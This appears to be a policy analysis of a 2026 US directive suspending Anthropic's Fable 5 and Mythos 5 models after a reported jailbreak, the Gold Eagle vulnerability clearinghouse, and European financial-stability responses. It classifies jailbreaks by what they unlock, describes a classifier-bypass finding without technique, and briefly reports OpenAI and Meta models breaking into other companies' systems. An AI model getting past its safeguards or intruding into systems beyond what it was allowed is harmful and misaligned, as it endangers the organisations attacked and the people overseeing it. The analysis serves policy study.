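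Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by the behaviour they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets past the classifiers only for requests that are probably harmless but that the company blocks as a safety margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic considered Amazon's finding minor and said on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

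The published evidence on the finding itself favours Anthropic. Anthropic's list of models is specific enough for others to check, and the government published no technical evidence. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. She got the report from Anthropic, but she is an outside expert and commented under her own name.

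Officials may have had a wider worry, which these tests don't settle, that a gap in Fable 5's safeguards could give attackers access to more dangerous capabilities. One official told Axios that other companies' models were not a national security threat because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. Fable 5 had Mythos-class capabilities behind its safeguards. When a weaker model repeats a result, this shows that the result was not very dangerous, but a skilled attacker might still have been able to get more out of Fable 5.

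But the same reasoning could apply to many other models. Anthropic believes that no developer can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and many security experts agree, according to Herrera and Nolan. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, developers could release almost no new models.

Some observers suspected a further motive, since Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon's supply-chain label in court. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, celebrated the directive. Other observers thought Anthropic had brought it on itself by advertising how dangerous its models were. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) cites the security researcher Peter Girnus, who wrote that a government will eventually believe a company that keeps calling its product a weapon. The reports about the NSA and the Korean company suggest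 that security officials had concerns before Amazon called, and that the jailbreak was not the only reason for the directive.

Anthropic did not deny that a government should be able to stop a release. Two days before the letter, Amodei had called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The company wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but it had received a phone call and then a letter that contained no reasons.

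### Approved users first, then the public

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again that he had decided "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. He removed the licence requirement for organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), the list covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Semafor did not name them, so it is unclear how many were banks.

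| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June, late evening | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US institutions, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations; talks on other partners continued |

The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. This makes sense if officials trusted the selected users more than the safeguards on a public product. The exemption also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, whom the first letter had cut off from both models even though some might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

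Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". The listed organisations' access to the model now depended on an official's discretion rather than on a contract with a supplier.

To restore access to Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. That figure doesn't cover other techniques, and the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic reported that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, had examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards, its view is hard to reconcile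 with an emergency control on the model they protected.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. Although Anthropic no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5, it said it was still coordinating with the government on access for the remaining Glasswing partners at home and abroad. Thus, after the legal control ended, the White House kept the informal say over recipients that it had acquired in April.

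### What defenders abroad lost

Australian organisations had been waiting for Mythos since April. Anthropic extended access to some of them at the start of June, but within days the US government stopped foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. Customers who used the models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same time, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic.

The immediate damage to foreign defences was probably small. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, and its safeguards blocked much of the security work defenders might have wanted it to do. Few organisations had Mythos 5. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online. Most companies mainly lost a good coding tool, and they could switch to an older model if they knew which of their systems used Fable 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to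 Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that a company might not know this, because some systems move to the newest model automatically.

The directive's larger effect was on planning. In a speech in late June, Therese McCarthy Hockey of APRA, Australia's bank supervisor, declined to judge the directive's merits but said that frontier AI now carried a "sovereign access risk" because a regulatory decision overseas could disrupt a critical process or a bank's cyber defences. She told boards to ask who controls access to a model, what happens if it is withdrawn and what the fallback is.

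This differs from the supplier failures that banks usually plan for. A cloud company can work to restore its service after an outage, but Anthropic could not lawfully restore foreign access without Lutnick's permission. Having a second supplier doesn't help much if both are American. A bank that had contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI, and tested switching between them every month, could still lose both through a single US government decision.

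APRA also told firms not to wait for frontier models before improving their security, and asked those with early access to share what they learned. This would preserve some of the benefit if access ended, because banks would keep the repairs they had already made.

### Can other countries protect themselves?

Woodward and Rogoyski use the episode to argue that a country could lose the best defensive tools while its enemies keep nearly equivalent ones. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, so almost every other country uses the best models on terms that a foreign government can change. Meanwhile, attackers can use open-weight models or misuse ordinary commercial accounts.

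The shutdown of 12 June is weaker support for Woodward and Rogoyski's argument than it first appears, because Americans lost the models too. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that nobody should read the shutdown as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally. The partial return of 26 June is better support, because officials chose to let American organisations, but not their foreign counterparts, regain access to Mythos 5. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that they are generalising from one case and that June may prove an aberration, but they expect governments to reuse a tool once they have seen it work.

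They do not recommend that every country train its own frontier model. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, and one frontier training cluster draws some 25 to 35 times as much. Instead, they propose a mixture of measures:

- Governments should negotiate guarantees of access, with published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exemptions for allies.
- Important organisations should have at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and a downloaded open-weight model that they have practised switching to.
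- Countries should buy enough domestic computing capacity to run such models for sensitive work, at a cost of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and smaller countries should share it.
- They should also pay for independent testing and technical training, without neglecting ordinary security.

The guarantees look like the least dependable of these. A US administration that believed it faced an urgent threat would probably want a national security exception, which would apply in exactly the situation that worries its allies. Woodward and Rogoyski's own comparison with satellite navigation supports this. Europe paid for its Galileo system despite decades of alliance with Washington, because assurances about American GPS were "never fully credible". Advance consultation would still help, because even a day's warning would let a bank move its work to another model in an orderly way.

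A downloaded model is more reliable because nobody can switch it off remotely. It is also weaker, since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months. A bank that fell back on one could still sort alerts, review code and rank patches, but it would miss some flaws that Mythos 5 could find. Running a large model also requires expensive hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for Kimi K3, which a big bank or finance ministry can afford but a small credit union cannot.

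Falling back on open-weight models also has political risks, because most of the leading ones are Chinese. Beijing could stop their release, and in July there were reports that Washington was considering restrictions on their use. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise storing the weights locally instead of relying on a hosting service. This is sensible, though a stored model falls further behind the frontier every month unless its owner can replace it.

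In Australia, the United States Studies Centre also sees no credible path to self-sufficiency and recommends managing the country's dependence on the United States. The Strategist's *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian* (2026), a commentary of 1 July, argues for domestic AI even if it is less capable. The two positions overlap, because a modest Australian model could serve as the fallback that managed dependence requires.

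### Would a developer report the next problem?

Governments depend on companies to tell them about weaknesses in models, and since June 2026 companies have had a reason to hesitate. About a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent, Anthropic, in which Amazon had invested at least $13 billion, lost its two best products. It is unclear whether Jassy expected this. One Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking that Amazon had "snitched". The next company to find a flaw in a partner's model might tell only the partner, or ask its lawyers before telling anyone.

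Developers also learned that cooperating early gave them limited protection. Anthropic had given the government access to Fable 5's safeguards before release and announced the date, and officials still stopped the model three days after launch. But a company that kept a serious jailbreak secret would now risk a worse reaction if officials heard of it from a competitor. One person familiar with events told Axios that the directive amounted to a de facto licensing regime and that companies "will not screw with the White House".

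The evidence since then is indirect, and most of it suggests more contact with officials. Anthropic promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, share new safeguards for testing and send officials its threat reports before publishing them. It also opened a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks in Fable 5. OpenAI agreed to the government's request for a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on the day Anthropic received its partial reprieve. In July and August, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems.

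None of this shows that developers have become more candid. Anthropic made its promises while it needed the government's goodwill, and the outside companies affected by the break-ins might have revealed them anyway. It would be more informative to know how often developers disclose harmless-looking test results that only they know about, but outsiders cannot count the results that a company withholds.

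Reporting problems would be less risky if the government's response were predictable. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the US government lacks both a standard process for judging such problems and proportionate remedies for them. Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it.

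By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first of these, because weaker models could do the same things. A shared scale could have given Jassy and Bessent a common way to discuss the finding on 11 June. But companies would be scoring flaws in their own products, and the Commerce Department could send another letter whatever the score.

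## July 2026 onward: the Gold Eagle clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities

By June 2026, models like Mythos were finding thousands of vulnerabilities in software, and each one had to reach someone who could fix it. On 14 July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse in the Treasury that collects reports of vulnerabilities, checks and ranks them, and coordinates the fixes. Companies take part voluntarily.

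### Thousands of flaws, few repairs

On 22 May, Anthropic gave figures for its own search of more than 1,000 open-source projects. It had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, the people who look after the code, and they had patched 75. Many of the reports were recent, and a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but some maintainers had also asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Anthropic did not say how many of the first Glasswing partners' 10,000-plus serious flaws had been fixed.

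Repairs go faster when the organisation that finds a flaw also owns the code. Aldasoro and colleagues found that monthly security fixes in the Firefox browser rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had access to the model and could change the browser without asking anyone. A company that finds a flaw in someone else's open-source code has to convince the maintainer, often a volunteer, that the flaw is real, and then wait for a fix.

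The number of critical vulnerabilities published each day had also nearly doubled since 2022–25, though not only because of AI. Anthropic's search of open-source software can account for only a small part of the rise. By November it had produced 230 entries in the public catalogue, about one a day since April, and many were not critical.

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of this search. On 2 November it listed 37,966 possible flaws, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects and knew of 629 patches, about 12% of the number reported. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). His count is probably lower because Anthropic withholds details of a flaw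 until its disclosure period ends. He also found that 1,654 of the ledger's 7,349 entries were duplicates.

The quality of the reports is disputed too. The outside firms judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be real. But Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, analysed 34 of the reports Anthropic sent him and concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities. Curl is unusually well checked, so real vulnerabilities may be harder to find in it than in most software. Anthropic also sends many findings to maintainers without outside review, often because the maintainers ask for everything at once. They get the reports sooner but have to check them themselves.

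Verifying suspected software flaws may become cheap. A Microsoft tool took about 22 minutes and $3.60 to check each suspected flaw in the Linux kernel, according to the Times Leader's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*. Someone still has to write a patch that doesn't break anything, and every user has to install it.

### Why a bank may not report what it finds

Aldasoro and colleagues argue that a firm gains less from finding and disclosing a flaw than the whole system does. Cheaper AI changes this problem but does not solve it, as a hypothetical example shows.

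Suppose forty banks use the same open-source library to process payment messages, and it contains a flaw that would cost each bank an expected $50,000 a year, or $2 million in total. If searching the library costs $300,000, no single bank will do it, although the forty together would save far more than that in the first year.

Now suppose a frontier model cuts the cost of the search to $10,000. One bank runs the search and finds the flaw. It can protect itself for another $5,000 by blocking the dangerous messages before they reach the library. Reporting the flaw properly would take $20,000 of its engineers' and lawyers' time and bring it almost no further benefit. The other 39 banks together still stand to lose $1.95 million a year.

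Cheaper searching removes the first obstacle, but the bank still has little reason to report the flaws it finds. One traditional incentive is a bug bounty, which a software maker pays to whoever reports a flaw, but Aldasoro and colleagues note that most bounty programmes are now cutting their payouts. The White House's launch statement offers no payment for reports, so Gold Eagle will change the bank's decision mainly if it makes reporting easier or safer.

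Two banks may also pay to search the same software library while nobody searches another. Part of Gold Eagle's job is to prevent this by coordinating who scans what, which officials call deconfliction.

### What the White House set up

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to form the clearinghouse with AI developers and critical infrastructure operators. The announcement came 12 days after that deadline. In its launch statement, the White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had already begun to take in and rank vulnerabilities.

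Besides Bessent's fears for the banking system, the Treasury was probably put in charge because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, as Cybersecurity Dive points out. Katie Moussouris, the security specialist who had read Amazon's report on Fable 5, objected that coordinating vulnerabilities is not the Treasury's mission and that it lacks the working relationships. Researchers and software makers have spent decades building trust with CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, and they also know CISA. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the security company Corridor, wanted the government to restaff CISA instead, because Congress had given it this job.

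In practice, CISA and CERT/CC do much of the work that needs technical experience. CISA runs the federal disclosure programme that Gold Eagle feeds. The Department of War's role is less clear. The order required the Treasury to consult the department through the NSA's director, and the launch statement lists the department as a partner without specifying its task. The department also sponsors the Software Engineering Institute, the part of Carnegie Mellon that contains CERT/CC.

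K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains that CERT/CC has run the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE) since 2020, and that the new part is a separate platform that collects AI-generated reports and passes some of them to VINCE. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* gives a similar account, based on CISA's August release. An early account, CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, confusingly described VINCE itself as a new platform for receiving reports.

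Anyone can report a flaw through VINCE, in some cases anonymously. CISA told people to keep using VINCE for ordinary reports and to send AI-discovered flaws to Gold Eagle, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). By 29 July, the administration had published no guidance on how a company becomes a full participant that also receives information, and it has not named the companies involved. Anthropic said it would take part, and an official told reporters that Gold Eagle would use Mythos and other closed models to look for flaws.

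### One flaw's route to the banks

Suppose the bank in the example does report the flaw in the payment library, which two volunteers maintain, and three other banks find the same flaw that week.

| Step | Documented | Inferred for this flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Gold Eagle accepts AI-discovered vulnerabilities in bulk | All four banks send their reports there |
| Validation | Gold Eagle checks reports and removes duplicates | Four reports become one |
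| Ranking | A team of government and industry engineers sets priorities; CISA and CERT/CC already have a method for sorting flaws by urgency | The team uses that method and puts the flaw near the top because it affects payments |
| Contact with the maintainers | Reports that meet CISA's requirements open a case in VINCE | The two volunteers get one clear report instead of four |
| Patch | Officials said the engineers would also work on fixes | An engineer drafts a patch, and the volunteers check and publish it |
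| Notice to banks | Gold Eagle is meant to send ranked information to public and private defenders | The Treasury, or a network such as FS-ISAC, tells banks when the patch is ready |

The ranking matters because attackers use few of the flaws that researchers find. The Times Leader cites a Google report that hackers had exploited only about 0.2% of the flaws disclosed in the first half of 2026. That figure covers only known attacks, and more may follow. Still, a team that could identify the few dangerous flaws would save defenders a lot of work.

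A central team cannot set the right patching order for every organisation. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Moussouris argues that at least two of the four criteria in CISA's own directive on ranking patches depend on the organisation. Patching the payment library may be urgent for a bank but irrelevant to a hospital. A bank would therefore still need to know which of its systems contain the library. In 2021, attackers exploited a flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source logging tool. CISA and companies spent months finding the affected products, partly because few software makers had recorded which open-source code they used.

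Distribution, the last step, is the least settled. At the launch, officials were still building a system to distribute vulnerability information without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. A leak becomes more likely as the number of recipients grows. If each recipient has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking a secret (an invented figure), the chance that at least one leaks it is about 5% with 50 recipients and 63% with 1,000. A warning sent to thousands of small banks before the patch is ready may therefore reach attackers too.

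Recent leaks suggest that this worry is realistic. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes two broken embargoes in October, though it doesn't connect either with Gold Eagle. Details of the php2shell flaw appeared on a public forum a day early, and somebody sent a batch of Linux kernel flaws to a public mailing list instead of the private one. Attempts to exploit php2shell began before most administrators knew there was anything to patch, according to the security company Akamai. The labels that tell recipients how far they may share such information have no legal force.

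Gold Eagle could reduce the risk by first warning a small group, such as payment operators and the companies that run systems for many banks. Most banks would learn of a vulnerability only when the patch came out. This seems the most sensible arrangement, but it would give the best-connected firms a head start, as Project Glasswing did.

### The legal risk of reporting

A bank that reports a flaw can create evidence against itself. If it tells Gold Eagle about a serious flaw in its payment system on 1 September and thieves exploit it on 1 October, customers' lawyers can ask what the bank did in between. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Pape (2026) relays a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that submissions could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. National banks have a particular reason to ask who can read their reports, because their supervisor is a bureau of the Treasury.

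The main protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It protects companies that meet its conditions from some lawsuits, from public-records requests and from antitrust claims over cooperating with competitors. It also gives them some protection from regulators' use of the information. The Act lapsed in September 2025, and Congress then revived it through short extensions, the latest of which was due to end on 30 September 2026. A White House official said at the launch that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

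A longer extension would not remove all the doubt. K&L Gates warns companies not to assume that a report sent through a university's platform counts as sharing with the federal government under the Act. Researchers outside the bank have even weaker protection. Since 2022, the Justice Department has directed federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but this policy doesn't stop private lawsuits or state prosecutions, and any administration can change it.

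Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* that companies may be especially reluctant to report flaws that have no fix yet. A clearinghouse needs those reports most. He wanted Congress to add clearer protection for firms that report flaws.

Supervisors could also push banks to take part. Consumer Finance Monitor suggests that US bank regulators may come to see participation, or at least attention to Gold Eagle's warnings, as part of sound risk management. A bank that ignored the clearinghouse might then have to explain why to an examiner. This pressure would probably bring in more banks but might also make them more careful about what they wrote down. It would not affect AI developers or independent researchers.

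### Who does the extra work?

Gold Eagle can filter out some duplicate reports and false alarms for maintainers, but it cannot speed up the volunteers who write patches. Moussouris also doubts that CERT/CC has enough analysts to handle the increased volume of reports. She told Cybersecurity Dive that without more funding, reports could wait weeks or months for human review.

If that happened, the four banks in the example might do better to contact the library's maintainers directly. Most finders will probably do so anyway. Dan Lorenc, head of the software security company Chainguard, expects people to go to Gold Eagle only when a flaw needs national coordination. Deconfliction also works only among participants, and researchers elsewhere will go on scanning whatever they like. Moussouris thought a more realistic aim was to stop US government agencies from duplicating one another's scans.

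She has proposed that governments pay open-source maintainers, hold commercial software makers liable for flaws, and require companies that profit from open-source code to help support it. Paying maintainers addresses the shortage most directly. In the invented example, the forty banks could each give the two volunteers $5,000 a year, a tenth of what the one flaw would cost each bank. But each bank would prefer the others to pay, which is the same incentive problem that discourages reporting.

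### A central store of unpatched flaws

A thief who stole a complete list of unpatched vulnerabilities would not need Mythos to find them. Moussouris calls such a list a "bug jackpot", because one break-in could replace attacks on a thousand separate organisations. The length of the list depends on how many flaws arrive and how long repairs take. If 100 new flaws arrive each week and repairs take 12 weeks on average, the list holds about 1,200 at any time. If repairs took six weeks, a thief could steal only about 600.

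Lists of unpatched vulnerabilities already exist outside the government. Anthropic's dashboard implies that about 4,450 of the findings the company had reported were still unpatched in November, though some were probably duplicates or false alarms. Gold Eagle gives attackers another target, which could become a larger one if many companies contribute.

Government agencies have made basic security mistakes. Moussouris notes that access keys to CISA's cloud systems sat in a public code repository for six months. This gives companies a reason to ask how the government will protect their reports, though it doesn't show that Gold Eagle is insecure.

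In November intruders got into another part of the Treasury, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions. FinCEN posted a notice on 24 November and said the incident had "resulted in unauthorized access to a limited subset of its systems" (Greig, 2026, *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident*). It took some systems offline, kept its main filing website running and extended deadlines for affected firms (Greig, 2026; Otto, 2026, *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline*). A spokesperson said investigators had so far found no evidence of a breach of its databases of bank reports and company owners.

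The notice does not mention Gold Eagle, and no public evidence links the breach to it. CERT/CC runs VINCE at Carnegie Mellon, so access to FinCEN's systems would not by itself give an intruder access to VINCE. The breach still matters to a bank deciding whether to report a flaw, because intruders got into a Treasury bureau that holds sensitive information about banks.

### Private schemes and foreign banks

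Several companies and one US state had started related schemes by August.

| Scheme | Who runs it | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Akrites | Linux Foundation, with support from Anthropic, Microsoft and others | Coordinates disclosure of open-source flaws |
| Athena | Chainguard, with Cisco, Cloudflare, JPMorgan Chase and others | Coordinates findings about open-source flaws |
| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | Sells fixes |
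| AI Cyber Defense Program | State of California | Finds flaws, strengthens networks and responds to incidents |

Stamos thought these private efforts made government involvement unnecessary. They have an advantage in trust and technical skill, and JPMorgan's membership of Athena already connects one of the largest banks to the people who repair open-source code. But a small bank may not belong to any such group. The government also knows things that private companies may not, such as which industries a hostile state is trying to break into, and this could help decide which flaws to fix first.

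The schemes could work together if they agreed on who reports flaws to whom, and Lorenc said the private groups hoped to do so. Otherwise, the payment library's two volunteers might receive reports of the same flaw from Gold Eagle, Akrites and Athena, each with a different publication date. CISA says Gold Eagle supplements private efforts, but that doesn't settle which date the volunteers should follow.

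Foreign banks have a smaller role in the plan. They can report flaws through VINCE and install public patches like anyone else. But the launch statement describes a service for the US government and American infrastructure, with no promise that foreign banks will get early warnings or a say in how flaws are ranked. So a flaw in software that only European banks use might rank low, even if it could do serious damage there.

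Foreign firms may also hesitate to submit vulnerabilities. K&L Gates notes that the Software Engineering Institute must fully disclose its affairs to its sponsor, the Department of War. That department includes the NSA, which could use an unpatched flaw for spying. There is no evidence that the NSA has taken flaws from Gold Eagle for this purpose. But the administration had published no confidentiality rules by late July, so a foreign bank would have had to submit largely on trust.

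CISA published a guide to vulnerability disclosure the day after the launch, with British, Dutch and Japanese agencies as partners, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. The guide helps organisations in those countries follow similar practices, but it doesn't make their banks members of the clearinghouse.

### No published results

By early December the administration had not published a list of Gold Eagle's participants or a count of the flaws it had received, validated or helped to fix. No public figures therefore support the administration's July claim to patch "at a speed and scale never seen before".

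Moussouris had recommended that repair rates, patch times and how often flaws recur be recorded before the programme began, so that outsiders could see whether it made a difference. VINCE's earlier cases could still provide a rough baseline. If, for example, the average patch time for flaws of similar severity fell from 60 days before July to 30 days afterwards, Gold Eagle might be part of the reason, though better AI tools for writing patches could also explain the change. The Treasury could publish such averages without naming a bank or describing an unpatched flaw.

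## April to December 2026: coordination between countries

Gold Eagle did not promise early warnings to foreign banks, even though those banks run much of the same software as American banks. Other governments had been looking for ways to cooperate since April 2026, mainly through international bodies of finance ministries, central banks and security agencies. These bodies had no authority over AI developers.

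### The spring meetings in Washington

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced a week earlier, dominated the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank in Washington in mid-April, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*. The finance ministers, central bankers and supervisors who attended had expected to discuss the Middle East conflict, government debt and private credit (lending by investment funds instead of banks).

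ECB president Christine Lagarde told Bloomberg TV that everybody wanted a framework to operate within, but that she did not think one existed. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), asked when authorities should write the rules. He said that if they acted too early, they might miss the target or distort the technology's development, but that if they waited too long, "things can get out of control".

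Bailey's dilemma mostly concerns rules for developers. Authorities can share information much earlier without that risk, and the FSB began with information sharing. Its representatives discussed Mythos on 15 April. Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, heads the FSB committee that monitors risks. He saw no immediate crisis and said the board would share what it had "so that everybody is working with the right information", according to Business Standard's *Financial Stability Board to share insights on Anthropic's Mythos*.

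Only a few FSB members had much information to share. US officials had spoken to Anthropic before the launch and Britain's AISI had tested the model, while some European regulators said they had not been kept informed. The FSB could not require the better-informed members to share what they knew.

### The briefing Bailey asked for

Bailey also asked Anthropic to explain Mythos to the FSB's members directly. On 18 May the Financial Times reported, citing two unnamed people, that the company had agreed. The FSB and Anthropic declined to comment on their recent contacts, according to The Irish Times. CNA's *Anthropic to brief global financial watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos* notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the Financial Times report. No one has publicly confirmed that the briefing took place or published an account of what Anthropic said.

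Even a full briefing would probably have left out the most sensitive details. The FSB's members include officials from the United States, China and Saudi Arabia. Anthropic would have had good reason not to describe unpatched flaws to so many governments, some of which have their own hackers. It could still have explained which kinds of system the model broke into most easily and how soon it expected competitors to catch up.

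In May, IMF officials wrote in a blog post that the new models "elevate cyber risk to a potential macro-financial shock", and urged countries to cooperate more closely. Finance ministers from the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, issued a communiqué on 19 May. A communiqué records what ministers agree on and may lead them to act in their own countries, but it does not bind AI developers.

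### How a cyberattack becomes a financial crisis

A "macro-financial shock" is one that harms both the financial system and the wider economy. Most cyberattacks on banks don't cause one, but Adrian and colleagues explain how an attack on a supplier that many banks share might. Payments stop, people lose confidence, and healthy banks may run short of cash within a day.

The last step can happen because a bank can run out of cash even when it owns far more than it owes. Most of its assets are loans, which it cannot sell within a few hours. A hypothetical example shows how the shortage can spread to a bank that nobody attacked.

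Suppose attackers disable a company that processes payments for several banks. Another bank, Northbank, uses a different supplier, so its own systems still work. It starts the day with €2 billion in cash, expects to receive €6 billion from other banks and has to pay out €6 billion. Half of the incoming money was due from banks that can no longer send it, so Northbank has €5 billion to cover €6 billion of payments. It can borrow the missing €1 billion or delay some payments, but a delay leaves the banks expecting that money short of cash too.

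Northbank's customers don't know which banks are safe, so they then move 2% of its €60 billion in deposits elsewhere. This raises the amount Northbank needs by €1.2 billion, to €2.2 billion. Customers of the disabled banks may want to leave too, but they can't send payments, so the first run may hit banks whose systems still work.

Other banks might normally lend Northbank the money, but during an attack they may keep their cash because they cannot tell whether Northbank will be the next victim. If Northbank and several others sell bonds to raise cash, bond prices fall. Traders who borrowed against such bonds must then provide more collateral, and some may have to sell as well.

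A central bank can interrupt this by lending to healthy banks against good collateral. But the loan doesn't repair the payment company's software, and the central bank needs working systems of its own to deliver the money. Adrian and colleagues advise central banks to include emergency lending in their plans for a cyberattack. They also want authorities to combine rehearsals for restoring computers with rehearsals for coping with a cash shortage, which are often held separately. Separate rehearsals could miss, for example, that a bank needs three days to restore its systems but has only enough cash for two.

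The evidence is better for the early steps than for the later ones. Adrian and colleagues cite outages in the euro area's TARGET payment services in February 2025 and the Bank of England's payment system in 2023, which show that technical problems can spread to core markets. Neither led to a general financial crisis. Frontier models make the full sequence more likely mainly by speeding up attacks on shared software. AI-generated rumours and fake messages could also make confidence fall faster.

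### Europe's "severe" warning

In June the ESRB rated systemic cyber risk in the EU "severe". It had rated the risk "elevated" in March, according to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). It adopted a formal warning on 25 June and published it on 7 July with a longer note.

In the note, the ESRB calls attackers' advantage in the short to medium term "decisive". Banks have to test every change, wait for slower suppliers and maintain old systems whose designers gave little thought to security. Their staff also assess each vulnerability separately, which works while serious flaws are rare but could overwhelm them if hundreds arrive at once. The ESRB expects the benefits for defenders to appear gradually over the next few years.

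This argument about the banks' constraints is convincing because it doesn't depend on any one model's score. The word "decisive" is harder to justify. The ESRB acknowledged there was little data on how the models performed outside tests, and the main test it cited was AISI's simulated network, which had no defenders. Attackers also had to obtain a comparable model, and in July the strongest ones were still restricted. The ESRB's forecast looked stronger by September, when open-weight models came close to Mythos Preview.

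The ESRB's second main concern was dependence on foreign developers. It named the French company Mistral as the only prominent developer with headquarters in the EU. Most others were in the United States, and some, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, were in China. A foreign government could use access to models as leverage, or permanently classify them as having both civilian and military uses, as governments once classified encryption. European banks could then lose business to better-protected competitors abroad.

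Part of the note was out of date when it appeared. It described Project Glasswing as effectively halted and Anthropic's latest models as available only to US nationals. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records that the US administration had by then lifted its export controls on both models. The ESRB's worry about European dependence remains reasonable, since the same officials could impose new controls, but Europe was not completely excluded, as the note had suggested it was.

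### Three invented crises

The note includes three hypothetical scenarios and gives no probabilities for them.

In the first, criminals use frontier models to attack small banks, investment firms and crypto companies. Most banks suffer only minor losses, but one fails and some crypto companies go bankrupt. Customers of small banks move their deposits to larger ones, and rating agencies downgrade the small banks, which raises their funding costs. This weakens small banks as a group, though no attack stops the whole financial system.

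The second scenario is espionage. Intelligence services get into most large EU banks and financial authorities within three months and stay hidden. The banks notice odd behaviour in their systems but dismiss most of it as noise. Payments continue as normal while foreign competitors use stolen plans to win business.

The third is closest to the financial crisis that Adrian and colleagues describe. A hostile state attacks payment and clearing systems while spreading false information to frighten the public. It then leaks its AI model so that criminals and activists can join in, and backup arrangements cannot cope with so many attacks at once.

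In the second and third scenarios, European authorities or institutions lack access to comparable models. This supports the ESRB's case for access, but the scenarios assume that access would matter a great deal without testing how much. The third also assumes that Europe has no common system for sharing the technical traces of an AI-driven attack. European authorities and banks could build one without permission from the US government or a developer, so it may be a more dependable first step than seeking access.

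### The ESRB's policy options

The most ambitious proposal in the ESRB's warning and note is for the EU to arrange timely access to new frontier models. Under the proposal, access would cover different kinds of financial firm in every member state, because giving it only to large banks or selected countries would divide the single market. The warning doesn't explain how the EU would persuade developers, or the US government, to agree.

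The note also points to the EU's AI Act, which could make models sold in Europe safer. But the Act can't force developers to sell there, and a company that found its requirements too burdensome might delay its European launch, so European defenders would wait longer for access.

Other proposals need less help from abroad:

- Operators of payment and settlement systems should review their defences, and supervisors should check that the systems are adequately protected.
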